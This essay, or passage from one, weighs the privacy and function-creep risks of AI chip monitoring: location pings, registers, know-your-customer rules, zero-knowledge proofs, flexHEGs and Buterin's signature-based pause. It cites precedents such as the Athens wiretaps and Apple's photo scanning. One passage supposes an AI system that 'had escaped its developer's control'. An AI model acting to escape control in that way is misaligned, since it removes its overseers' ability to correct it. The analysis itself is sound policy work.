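Much of the AI-specific opposition starts from computer security. Ball considers domestic American use of on-chip governance, with a mechanism that examines a chip's computations for malicious use. He writes that this would be at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI computing hardware" and at worst "a backdoor giving government the option to surveil all AI computing" on those chips. He cites the Chinese intrusion into American phone networks that came to light in 2024, which relied at least partly on wiretap access that federal law had required for the police. Rules about which American officials could use that access would not have stopped a foreign intelligence service from turning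 it to its own purposes.

Ball accepts some oversight. He would let private bodies, licensed by the government, certify AI developers, and he considers it a reasonable safeguard for developers to monitor for illicit requests. He favours private bodies partly because he thinks companies would share more information if they trusted that it would not reach "an aggressive regulator", including one from a neighbouring agency. Keeping the information in private hands only partly addresses this worry about function creep, because a government can often subpoena a private body.

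Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., takes a blunter position on GPUs, the processors that run most AI. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," he wrote in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. His main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while letting the government obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws that would have let outsiders tamper with it, and the government's access undermined users' trust. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to be emphatic. China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Reber made an exception for optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence began as such software, but foreign neoclouds can no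 longer decline it.

These objections are strongest against mechanisms that read computations or disable chips remotely. Representative Bill Foster's original plan included a form of disabling. Reuters reported in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting, as well as rules to track them. The draft Chip Security Act was more cautious. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it prohibited any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and it postponed more invasive measures until after a feasibility study. An opponent would reply that the postponed measures may well return. The backdoor objection hardly applies to a customer register or a visit by inspectors, because neither needs a way into the chip.

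Some state legislators want to protect computing by statute. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in 2025, lets the state restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when doing so is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Such laws would probably do little against AI monitoring. A state law cannot override a valid federal one, and chip exports are a federal matter. The Montana act also covers only restrictions, and a meter that just records what a chip does may not restrict anything. Even if it did, the state could cite the need to prevent a catastrophe, which is about as compelling an interest as a government could have.

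### Resilience in place of surveillance

Some of Bostrom's critics doubt that surveillance is the right response even to the dangers he describes. They would rather make society harder to hurt, for example with cheap vaccines and protective equipment against engineered diseases. This approach is attractive partly because such defences have few secondary uses and would not help the police find suspects. Bostrom could reply that if masks and vaccines were enough, the disease would not be a black ball in his sense. The critics' best answer is that this reply leaves open whether any real technology fits his definition, and that spending on defences makes it less likely that one will.

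In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposes two other measures. He would map possible technologies to find the dangerous ones in advance, and try to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He suspects that totalitarian repression creates many such people. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. If Ćirković is right, expanded surveillance could produce some of the attackers it was supposed to catch, even when its designers meant well. A novel is thin evidence for this, and Ćirković offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's rather than as a refutation.

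### The 2026 dispute over domestic surveillance

A contract dispute in early 2026 hinted at how governments might want to use AI. The US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then signed an agreement with the department. According to *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, they agreed that OpenAI's models would not be used for domestic mass surveillance, including analysis of commercially available data about Americans. OpenAI would also not work with the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, for the time being.

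The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, and the dispute does not prove that it was planning any. But officials were willing to punish a supplier over a limit they said they had no wish to cross. An opponent of standing monitoring could reasonably infer that a government will resist outside limits on its future choices, whatever it currently intends. The dispute is weaker evidence about registers of chips or cloud customers, because it concerned models that can analyse data. The department also accepted OpenAI's version of the surveillance limit, which suggests that a supplier can sometimes obtain one.

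The OpenAI employee worries more about whether anyone can tell when a government breaks such contracts, particularly in classified work, than about how they are worded. In his example, the leaders of a tax agency staffed by AI could order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent would see only an ordinary file, without the wider context that might make a human employee suspicious. The agency could misuse the records it already holds even without AI oversight infrastructure, though more records would give it more to misuse.

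### What opponents must accept in an emergency

If an emergency came and nobody had built the monitoring, governments would have to rely on court orders, billing records, electricity data and the cooperation of companies they already knew. These would probably fail against a developer that hid a data centre or ignored an order, and chip meters would take years to deploy. Opponents must also accept Bostrom's point that a frightened government might then build something worse than the system they had prevented.

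Sanchez was writing about terrorism, and his argument includes no estimate of the harm a missed attack might do. The OpenAI employee openly accepts the trade, writing that Americans have always been "willing to trade some safety to protect our freedom." He adds that the country still has two oceans, thousands of nuclear weapons and an enormous military budget. Those protect against foreign powers, but they would do little about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control in Virginia. Someone who believes such a system could kill a large share of humanity needs another reason not to build the monitoring. They might argue that the monitoring would not stop the disaster, or that a state equipped with it would be a similarly large danger.

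Refusing to build also achieves less when companies install monitoring equipment for their own reasons. A government can demand the data from that equipment even if it paid for none of it, and Nvidia's tool is already checking where chips are. To be consistent, opponents would therefore have to seek limits on what companies collect and how long they keep it, as well as on what the state builds. They can still support preparations that require no new equipment, such as training inspectors and deciding in advance who may order a halt. These would save time in an emergency without creating a standing record of anyone's computing, though they would not reveal hidden data centres.

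## The case for building only monitors that resist other uses

The people who would build monitoring early and the people who would build none mostly disagree about whether to trust governments with the equipment. A third group would build limits into the equipment itself, restricting what it can reveal or do, because legal limits last only as long as the authorities choose to keep them. A later legislature can repeal a purpose limitation, and a later official can reinterpret one, but officials cannot hand over records that were never made.

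In the Rotterdam example, American officials could name the company behind a set of chips because their register listed every end-user. If they had no register and each chip could only confirm that it was in a permitted country, they could not identify the company for the Dutch detectives, even if they wanted to.

### Deciding what each party may learn

The general method is called structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal that a bag is safe without revealing what else is inside. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the method to AI. The aim there is to serve an agreed purpose while leaving as little room as possible for other uses of the data.

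Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles to restricting information to its intended use. Anyone who receives a piece of information can copy and reuse it. It is also hard to share one fact without sharing others. For example, a driving licence shown to prove someone's age also reveals their address. And an overseer appointed to prevent misuse usually has to see the data, so the overseer could misuse them too.

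A system may need up to five properties to get around these obstacles. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company's training run stayed under a legal limit on computation.

- Input privacy: the regulator gets an answer without seeing the company's code, data or meter readings.
- Output privacy: the regulator cannot work backwards from the answer to those details. "Under the limit" gives away much less than an exact total.
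- Input verification: the regulator can check that the readings came from the company's real chips.
- Output verification: the regulator can check that the company added up the readings correctly.
- Flow governance: everyone with a stake in the data has some assurance about who can change the arrangement.

Function creep is mainly a problem of flow governance. Even if the other four properties worked perfectly, a new government could replace the question about computation with one about a company's customers. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the tools "morally agnostic" and warning that a system's designers may have different ideals from its users.

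### Protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Attested computation is one way to get a private but trustworthy answer. Some processors have a sealed-off area that runs an agreed program on data the machine's owner cannot read. The processor then signs a statement of which program it ran, using a key the manufacturer built in. An auditor receives the result and can check the signature to confirm which program produced it. An evaluator could test a developer's model this way without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or showing the developer the test questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have already built a prototype.

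Both sides have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical protection, which is imperfect. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors. The attack required physical access to the machine, but the company under inspection often has that access.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It then runs the computation and generates a mathematical proof that those weights produced the stated result from the stated input. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and the check reveals nothing more about the weights.

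These proofs are slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single step of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proofs of a model's answers are closer to practical use. In September *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them, and judged the cost to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use with frontier models. By November Xia and colleagues had listed a system from the vendor Attestable that handles 53 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip. The judgement in *Beyond Training* may therefore be out of date for answers, but it still holds for training.

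A developer can save time by proving only a model's score on a test. In the protocol described in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and an acceptable range of scores. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test passages, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then proves the score. For the operations the prototype covers, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor learns the score but does not see the weights or the training data.

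The auditor also learns nothing about how the developer trained the model, so this protocol could not show whether a training run broke a limit on computation. The auditor has wide freedom in choosing what to test. Liang and colleagues mention testing a model's fairness, whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether it has memorised a particular passage. A government could use the same protocol to measure how readily a model criticises the president. The developer would see the test passages and could object to them, but the cryptography would work equally well for this improper test.

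### Splitting control among several institutions

Cryptography can also divide a power so that nobody holds all of it. Adi Shamir published the classic method in 1979. To split a secret number *s* among five institutions so that any three can recover it, a dealer picks random numbers *a* and *b* and draws the curve

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

Each institution receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and so reveal *s*, but two are consistent with every possible value of *s*, so two institutions that pool their points learn nothing about it. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.) Later methods let three of the five institutions sign an order jointly without assembling the whole key in one place.

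Such a scheme fails if any three institutions collude or give in to the same pressure. If each had a 10 per cent chance of giving in over a decade, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of the five would do so would be just under 1 per cent. But if all five were subject to the same legislature, one statute could compel them all, and the protection would depend on resistance to that statute. Five agencies in Washington are therefore much weaker protection than three institutions in three rival countries.

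The default when signatures are missing also matters. One key-holder's refusal protects everyone recorded in a log that stays sealed until all the key-holders sign, but it shuts everyone down if chips need all those signatures to keep running.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a scheme of the second kind in January 2025. He would rather begin by making people legally liable for harm done with AI. The pause was his choice if the world needed "something more ‘muscular’ than liability rules", as Bitcoinist quoted him. In Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, it works roughly like this:

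1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Every week three major international institutions, at least one of them without military ties, sign a permission to continue.
3. Hardware that receives all three signatures runs for another week. Otherwise it stops.
4. The signatures name no particular machine, so a permission that works for one machine works for all of them.

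The scheme is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The institutions would learn nothing about what any chip was computing. They also could not switch off one newspaper's servers or quietly exempt an army. Buterin thinks a military exemption is likely under a pause based on law alone. He also thinks the nuisance of weekly signatures would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops.

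Other licensing schemes are more selective. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that operate only with a cryptographic licence. If a government issued a separate licence for each device, it could punish a single owner by withholding the licence for that owner's device.

Buterin's pause is probably the design least open to function creep, because such a blunt power has hardly any ordinary use and would not help the police. But its bluntness would also make it hard to use in a real emergency. To stop one reckless developer, the institutions would have to shut down the same kind of hardware in hospitals and banks, so they might wait too long. Any one institution could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute. Someone would still have to check that manufacturers had fitted the chip. Buterin suggests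 random inspections. Others have proposed registers of hardware for a pause, but these would bring back some of the records that his signatures avoid.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design, which Petrie and colleagues call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, combines most of these methods. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. Because this processor can access everything that goes in or out of the chip, privacy depends on how little information leaves the enclosure.

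As a model trains, the guarantee processors issue signed receipts for the work done on each chip. They can then combine the receipts into a vaguer claim. If three chips did *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations, the regulator might learn only that the total was below *L*. A chip could likewise report its location only as "in an allowable area". Everyone would have to trust the enclosure, the supply chain and the people who control the software. Petrie and colleagues would publish the design so that rival governments could audit it, and opening the enclosure would wipe the chip's keys.

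Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than circuits scattered across the chip, but it creates a single point of failure. The cheapest alternative is to read the counters in existing chips. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined cheat, because firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, can access the counters.

A flexHEG can just verify claims, or it can also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run above a limit. The chip's owner, one government or several governments could set those rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a workable version in which a few major states must all sign every change to the rules. A majority vote would be quicker, but the majority could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. Requiring unanimity makes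 such abuse harder, but it also lets the state least worried about risk block any new restriction.

The rules would also expire, perhaps every three months, and a chip without a current version would lock. This stops owners from avoiding new restrictions by never updating, but it would also let a state that had secretly freed its own chips disable everyone else's by refusing to sign the next version. The suggested remedy is to let some fraction of the signatories, such as a majority, extend the old rules. Another safeguard would be a permanent guarantee that small clusters of chips could run anything, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a "bill of rights". This guarantee would be very hard to build, and early flexHEGs would probably lack it.

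Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that states will agree to such a system only if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons. In that case, they argue, states will demand some form of oversight anyway, and flexHEGs would make it more private. But in their sketch of how the technology might spread, adoption starts well before any such consensus. Companies first buy security features to protect their models, and governments then require the features in certain foreign data centres for export control. The features become part of an international agreement, the use that justifies the design, only after they have served these two other purposes.

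### How earlier systems held up

The best-known test of the third position came in 2020, when Apple and Google built a system to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth and kept the codes they received for about two weeks. A user who tested positive could publish the codes their phone had sent. Other phones checked the list for matches, so the record of who had met whom never left the phones.

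France, Britain and, at first, Germany wanted a central server to do the matching, which would have shown health officials more about how the disease was spreading. Such apps worked badly on iPhones because Apple restricted Bluetooth in the background. France's digital minister, Cédric O, publicly asked Apple to lift the restriction, but it did not. Germany switched to the Apple and Google system in April 2020. Britain followed in June, after its own app detected only 4 per cent of iPhones in a trial on the Isle of Wight. France went ahead with a central system, and its app alerted 14 people in the first three weeks.

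Governments that adopted the Apple and Google system could obtain some statistics and the codes of infected users who chose to share them, but not a list of anyone's contacts. Their police therefore had no such list to request, whereas Singapore's police could demand data from its TraceTogether system. The limited data were still useful. Wymant and colleagues, in *Nature* (2021), estimated that the app in England and Wales had prevented roughly 284,000 to 594,000 infections by the end of 2020, depending on the method used.

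But the protection depended partly on the companies' own rules. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update to the English and Welsh app that would have let infected users upload a list of the venues they had visited, because their terms banned collecting location data. Scotland collected venue visits anyway, through a separate app. The ban was only a policy, and it held because two companies controlled almost every smartphone. Getting the same result with AI chips would depend on Nvidia refusing a government, or on a government allowing the refusal. In 2021 the research firm AppCensus also found that Android phones were copying the system's codes into a log that some pre-installed apps could read, and Google had to issue a fix.

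AI monitoring would be a harder test than contact tracing. Few people had anything to gain by cheating a contact-tracing app, but a developer hiding a forbidden training run would have a strong reason to feed the monitor false data.

Apple's plan to scan photos shows that a system can hide data well and still let its operator change what it searches for. In August 2021 the company announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service with digital fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would learn nothing about an account until it had about 30 matches, after which staff could look at the matching images. But the software would have worked equally well with fingerprints of protest posters. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, warned in *The Washington Post* that an operator could swap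 in a different list without users noticing. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), fourteen security experts argued that only policy would keep such scanning to its original target.

Apple promised to refuse any government that asked it to scan for other images. It also planned to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions, and to put the same list on every phone in a form that auditors could check. These measures would have protected against a secret change or one aimed at a single person, but less so against an open legal order from a country where Apple wanted to keep selling phones. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 an Apple executive, Erik Neuenschwander, made essentially the same argument as the critics, writing that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

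The weakest kind of protection is a rule that only authorised people may use a powerful interface. Telephone networks have functions that let the police listen to a suspect's calls with a court order. In 2004 and 2005 unknown outsiders used such functions in Vodafone's Greek network to tap more than 100 mobile phones, including those of Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, senior ministers and the mayor of Athens. Prevelakis and Spinellis explained in *The Athens Affair* (2007) that Vodafone had not bought the system needed to use the functions lawfully, but they were part of software it had installed for other reasons. This is an uncomfortable precedent for any standby capability, because the outsiders used functions that Vodafone itself had never switched on.

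The intrusion into American phone networks that Ball cited was much larger. It was the work of Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. By the end of 2024 officials had counted at least nine American telecommunications companies as victims. The hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of fewer people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information that the police had requested under court orders, and they targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. In December 2024 American officials recommended a technical limit, advising people at risk to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which the phone companies cannot read.

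### Objections and replies

Whoever can update a system's firmware can undo most of its restrictions. Buterin's pause cannot single out one user as long as the trusted chip accepts only general signatures, but an update could make it accept individual ones. Permanent firmware would prevent such changes, but it could not be repaired, so anyone who found a flaw could exploit it indefinitely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a compromise in which updates are optional, so owners would accept only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect them from abusive new rules but would also let them decline urgent security fixes. According to the report, restricting future rules in other ways is technically hard, partly because nobody knows how to define an unfair rule precisely enough for a chip to detect one.

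*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that the hardware's capabilities should be updatable because the technology and the needs of governance are changing fast. That is a sensible reason, but being able to update a system for unforeseen dangers also makes it possible to adapt it to unforeseen political demands.

A legislature can also change the list of permitted questions. The owner of a flexHEG would always know what it was verifying and could refuse an illegal demand, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. But a new statute could make the demand legal and the refusal a crime. A better defense of technical limits is that the statute would take time to have any effect. If a chip has no means of answering a question, the government must order a new design and then wait years for the new chips to replace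 the old ones. Koops defined function creep partly by its being imperceptible, but people would notice a change that requires rebuilding the hardware, and they could respond by voting. This defense works only for limits built into the hardware, because a three-month update cycle would leave opponents much less time.

Stronger verification also tends to reveal more. A company can prove that one model used less than a certain amount of computation while disclosing very little. To prove that it trained no other large model, it has to account for all the work its chips do, and Petrie and colleagues would have it show that the totals add up to the full capacity of its data centres. The guarantee processors might keep the details private. But some claims, such as whether a model is "safe", are too vague for a chip to check, so the company may have to show an inspector the detailed logs. Closing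 loopholes can be more intrusive still. A developer might evade a limit on model size by splitting one large system into several smaller models that pass messages to each other. One remedy Petrie and colleagues suggest is to require an authenticated connection between each model and an individual human user, which would mean checking the identity of the people who use the models.

thedavidsj, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to block only the excessively risky uses of AI chips while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there was probably none. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* compares the chips with uranium. Inspectors can make sure that uranium goes only into power stations without watching anyone who uses the electricity. But AI chips, like electricity, are general-purpose,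 so controlling how they are used means looking at what people do with them. thedavidsj still accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* takes the opposite view. It defends the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", under which the United States and China would track AI chips and either country could eventually halt them. The essay compares this with the rules for factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines such as Xanax. They cause doctors and patients a great deal of trouble, including missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but have not led to anything like a surveillance state. The essay adds that AI companies already read some users' conversations and discuss whether to report them to the police, while Plan A would stop consumer AI services from keeping users' data. But it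 concedes that a later government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as a ban on new openly downloadable models, and drop the parts that spread it.

The two writers are partly addressing different questions. A regulator can learn how many chips a company has, or how much computation went into a model, while exposing few people, but usually can't learn what the computation was for without exposing more. Petrie and colleagues admit that when someone uses AI to look for flaws in software, the chip cannot detect whether that person means to repair or exploit them. The case for technical limits is therefore strongest for an agreement to slow or stop large training runs, and weakest for catching individuals who misuse a model.

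### What each design limits

The designs differ in what they would leave for a government to misuse. Some limit stored data, so that the authority has no record to search. Others limit control, so that no single authority can make the system act, or so that it can act only on everyone at once. The rest leave the data or the power intact and use a lock or a rule to restrict who may use them.

| Design | What it limits | What a hostile government could still try |
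|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google's exposure notification | Stored data | Collect the data through another app |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Stored data | Require proofs about new questions |
| Buterin's pause | Control | Pressure one institution into stopping everything |
| FlexHEG that only verifies | Stored data, if the chip discards its detailed logs | Order an update that keeps or reports more |
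| FlexHEG that enforces rules | Control, if rival states must all sign | Persuade the other signatories |
| Attested computation | Access | Compel the manufacturer or break the hardware |
| Logs sealed with three-of-five keys | Access | Compel three key-holders |
| Apple's photo scanning | Access to photos, but not the choice of target | Order additions to the list |
| Police wiretap interfaces | Access | Change the law or ignore it |

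Limits on stored data best protect people's past activity, because a new government cannot search records that its predecessor never kept, but they do not stop it from starting a new collection. Shared control is better at preventing future misuse, provided that the key-holders answer to different governments, and a design could combine the two. Sealed logs are much weaker than they look, since everything in them can be read once three key-holders agree or somebody steals the keys. If AI monitoring can work with yes-or-no answers about large quantities of computation, the stronger designs may be enough. If it needs customers' names, conversations or detailed logs, the remaining protection is mostly a limit on access, and the Greek and American wiretaps show how that can fail.

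## What AI monitoring would record, and what else it could be used for

Whether monitoring AI also means monitoring people depends mostly on what is recorded. A chip's location record contains a serial number and some timings, while a record of what someone typed into a chatbot may include their illness, their debts and their opinion of the government. Existing and proposed AI monitoring covers both, along with several kinds of record in between.

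### Location verification

A server at a known position sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far the chip is from the server.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The message had to go out and back, so each leg took at most 5 milliseconds, in which light covers about 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of that speed, which gives a more realistic limit:

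distance ≤ ½ × 0.010 s × 200,000 km/s = 1,000 km

Any time the chip spent preparing its reply lowers the maximum distance further. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but it can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. Because a smuggler can't speed up a reply, a quick one is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, since a smuggler may have delayed it or the network may have been busy.

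The record consists of the chip's identifier, the server used, the time, the delay and the signature. It contains nothing about the computation, so no one could tell from it whether the chip was training a weapons model, rendering a cartoon or sitting idle.

Using several servers narrows the area to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify a city but usually not a building. CSET compared timed pings with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that only pings and physical inspections met all of the group's standards, and that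 inspections did not catch more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of more than 10 million simulated scenarios. This is good news for privacy, because a ping reveals much less than a physical inspection.

Nvidia is requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that collects more data than a ping does. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers over 100,000 chips and combines reply delays with telemetry, the readings that servers send about their condition. When Nvidia introduced the tool, it listed power use, utilisation and memory bandwidth among these readings. They help engineers find failing servers, but they also show when a customer is busy. Nvidia's stated reason for the requirement is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion", as Martin (2026) reported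 in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That purpose alone would not require data on how busy the chips are.

Location checks could become surveillance of individuals if the list of products they cover changed. People don't carry data-centre chips around with them, but the same software on a laptop would record its owner's trips from city to city.

### The Chip Security Act

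In March, a committee voted 42 to 0 to advance the act that would make such checks compulsory, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. By early December it was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill with two other chip measures. They needed only the consent of Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who gave it on 3 December, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

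Chip makers publicly object that tracking is unproven. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately gave assurances to the contrary but never put them in writing. China worries about backdoors. These objections concern commerce, security and sovereignty, and have little to do with the privacy of chatbot users.

The details matter more for function creep. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a full text for the defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), though negotiators could still change the wording. It would work in stages:

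1. The Commerce Department studies possible mechanisms and reports to Congress within 210 days.
2. Within a year it issues a final rule requiring a mechanism on exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a site audit, a company's signed statement that its chips are all accounted for, a timed ping or something else that works. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies.
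3. Within two years, and annually for three years after that, it assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed. It then has up to two years after an assessment to require them.

Commerce could also keep the register of exported chips and their end-users. To fill it in, the department could demand information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or shipping the chips. The end-user of a data-centre chip is normally a company, so the register would mostly name companies. A person might appear as a contact or as the owner of a very small firm.

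Some of the limits are substantial. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Commerce would have to keep updating its product list to maintain the second exclusion. Together, the exclusions would keep location checks off American laptops and games consoles, and Congress would have to pass another act to repeal either exclusion.

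The limits on use are weaker. The amendment adopts the confidentiality clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the information Commerce collects is largely exempt from public-records requests unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. But the clause also requires the agencies that enforce export controls to share relevant information with each other, so it protects a chip's owner from journalists and competitors much better than from federal investigators. The Dutch detectives in the Rotterdam example could probably get the information only if the Secretary decided that releasing it was in the national interest. The amendment sets no date for deleting entries, does not forbid other uses of them, and has no sunset clause.

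Its wording on kill switches is also loose. Nothing in the section may be "construed to direct" the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. This means only that Congress would not be ordering such features, and the same list preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. The later assessments would also cover "any other method" of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. If a future Secretary decided that "unauthorized use" included running certain computations, the law could become a basis for monitoring what chips do as well as where they are, without a new vote. The phrase leaves room for that interpretation, though the Secretary would have to give priority to reducing confidentiality and security risks, and a company could challenge the interpretation.

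Supporters already have a second use for the register in mind. Rehman wants to require Commerce to keep it, partly because the records "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". Rehman may well be right, but treaty verification would still be a secondary use of a record that Congress had justified as a way to combat smuggling.

### Site audits

Auditors would compare the serial numbers in the racks with a list, and record the address, the date and anything missing. They would also meet employees, see who else had equipment in the building, and perhaps ask for the visitors' book. Their notes would identify some staff, but rarely the people using the computers remotely.

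An audit could become surveillance if the auditors took away a copy of the customer list. Huizenga's amendment neither requires nor forbids this, so Commerce would have to set any limits in its own rules or in its instructions to the auditors. A signed company statement avoids the problem almost completely because no outsider enters the building, but Commerce then has to trust the company. The amendment accepts such statements mainly from American companies that keep continuous control of their chips.

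### Registers of data centres and training runs

The 2023 executive order created the closest thing the United States has had to a register of large AI projects. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each.

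Crossing the main threshold would take roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months, if each achieved about 40 per cent of its peak speed. No student or small business would use anywhere near that much computing power, so the register concerned a few companies and some of their executives. To turn the register into a tool for watching people, a government would have to lower the threshold enormously or add a field, such as the names of a cluster's customers. Adding the field would be much easier, because the companies already know their customers.

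The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. If a company asked for confidential treatment, officials could not publish its information unless the president decided that withholding it would harm national defence. An official who deliberately broke this rule risked up to a year in prison. As with the 2018 export law, the rule mainly restricted publication, and it set no date for destroying the reports.

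The government had begun collecting reports by January 2024. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making them quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later. The revocation did not require the government to delete what companies had already sent.

A government could also build a register of data centres from records made for other reasons. Since 2024 the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their location, operator, electricity use and data traffic. The requirement is meant to improve energy efficiency, and the public sees only aggregated figures. The individual entries could help an AI regulator find undeclared training. That would also be function creep, but from ordinary regulation to AI safety.

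### Know-your-customer rules

Customer records are the first layer that routinely contains people's names. In January 2021, Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, because criminals and foreign spies were renting American servers to launch attacks. Biden's 2023 order extended the scheme to AI. Cloud companies would have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

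Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024. Cloud companies would have collected each foreign customer's:

- name and address;
- means and source of payment, such as a card or account number;
- email address and telephone number;
- internet addresses used to reach the account, with the time of each visit.

The first three items resemble what a bank asks for. The fourth is a log of behaviour that can show roughly where a person was when they logged in and when they usually work. Companies would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and the rule set no maximum. The 2021 order required Commerce to limit outsiders' access to the records except where the law allowed it, but the law allows access under a valid subpoena.

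Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the AI part of the scheme but left the 2021 order in place. Commerce had never finalised the rule. In this small case, officials added a new purpose to a monitoring proposal before any customer had submitted information. They did so openly and asked for public comments, so Koops might not call it creep.

Export controls have since brought back part of the same duty. In its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told cloud companies to treat certain foreign-headquartered customers as a warning sign if they wanted help training an advanced model. BIS has now repealed most of that rule and replaced it with a control that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the new control aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the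 restrictions on shipping chips.

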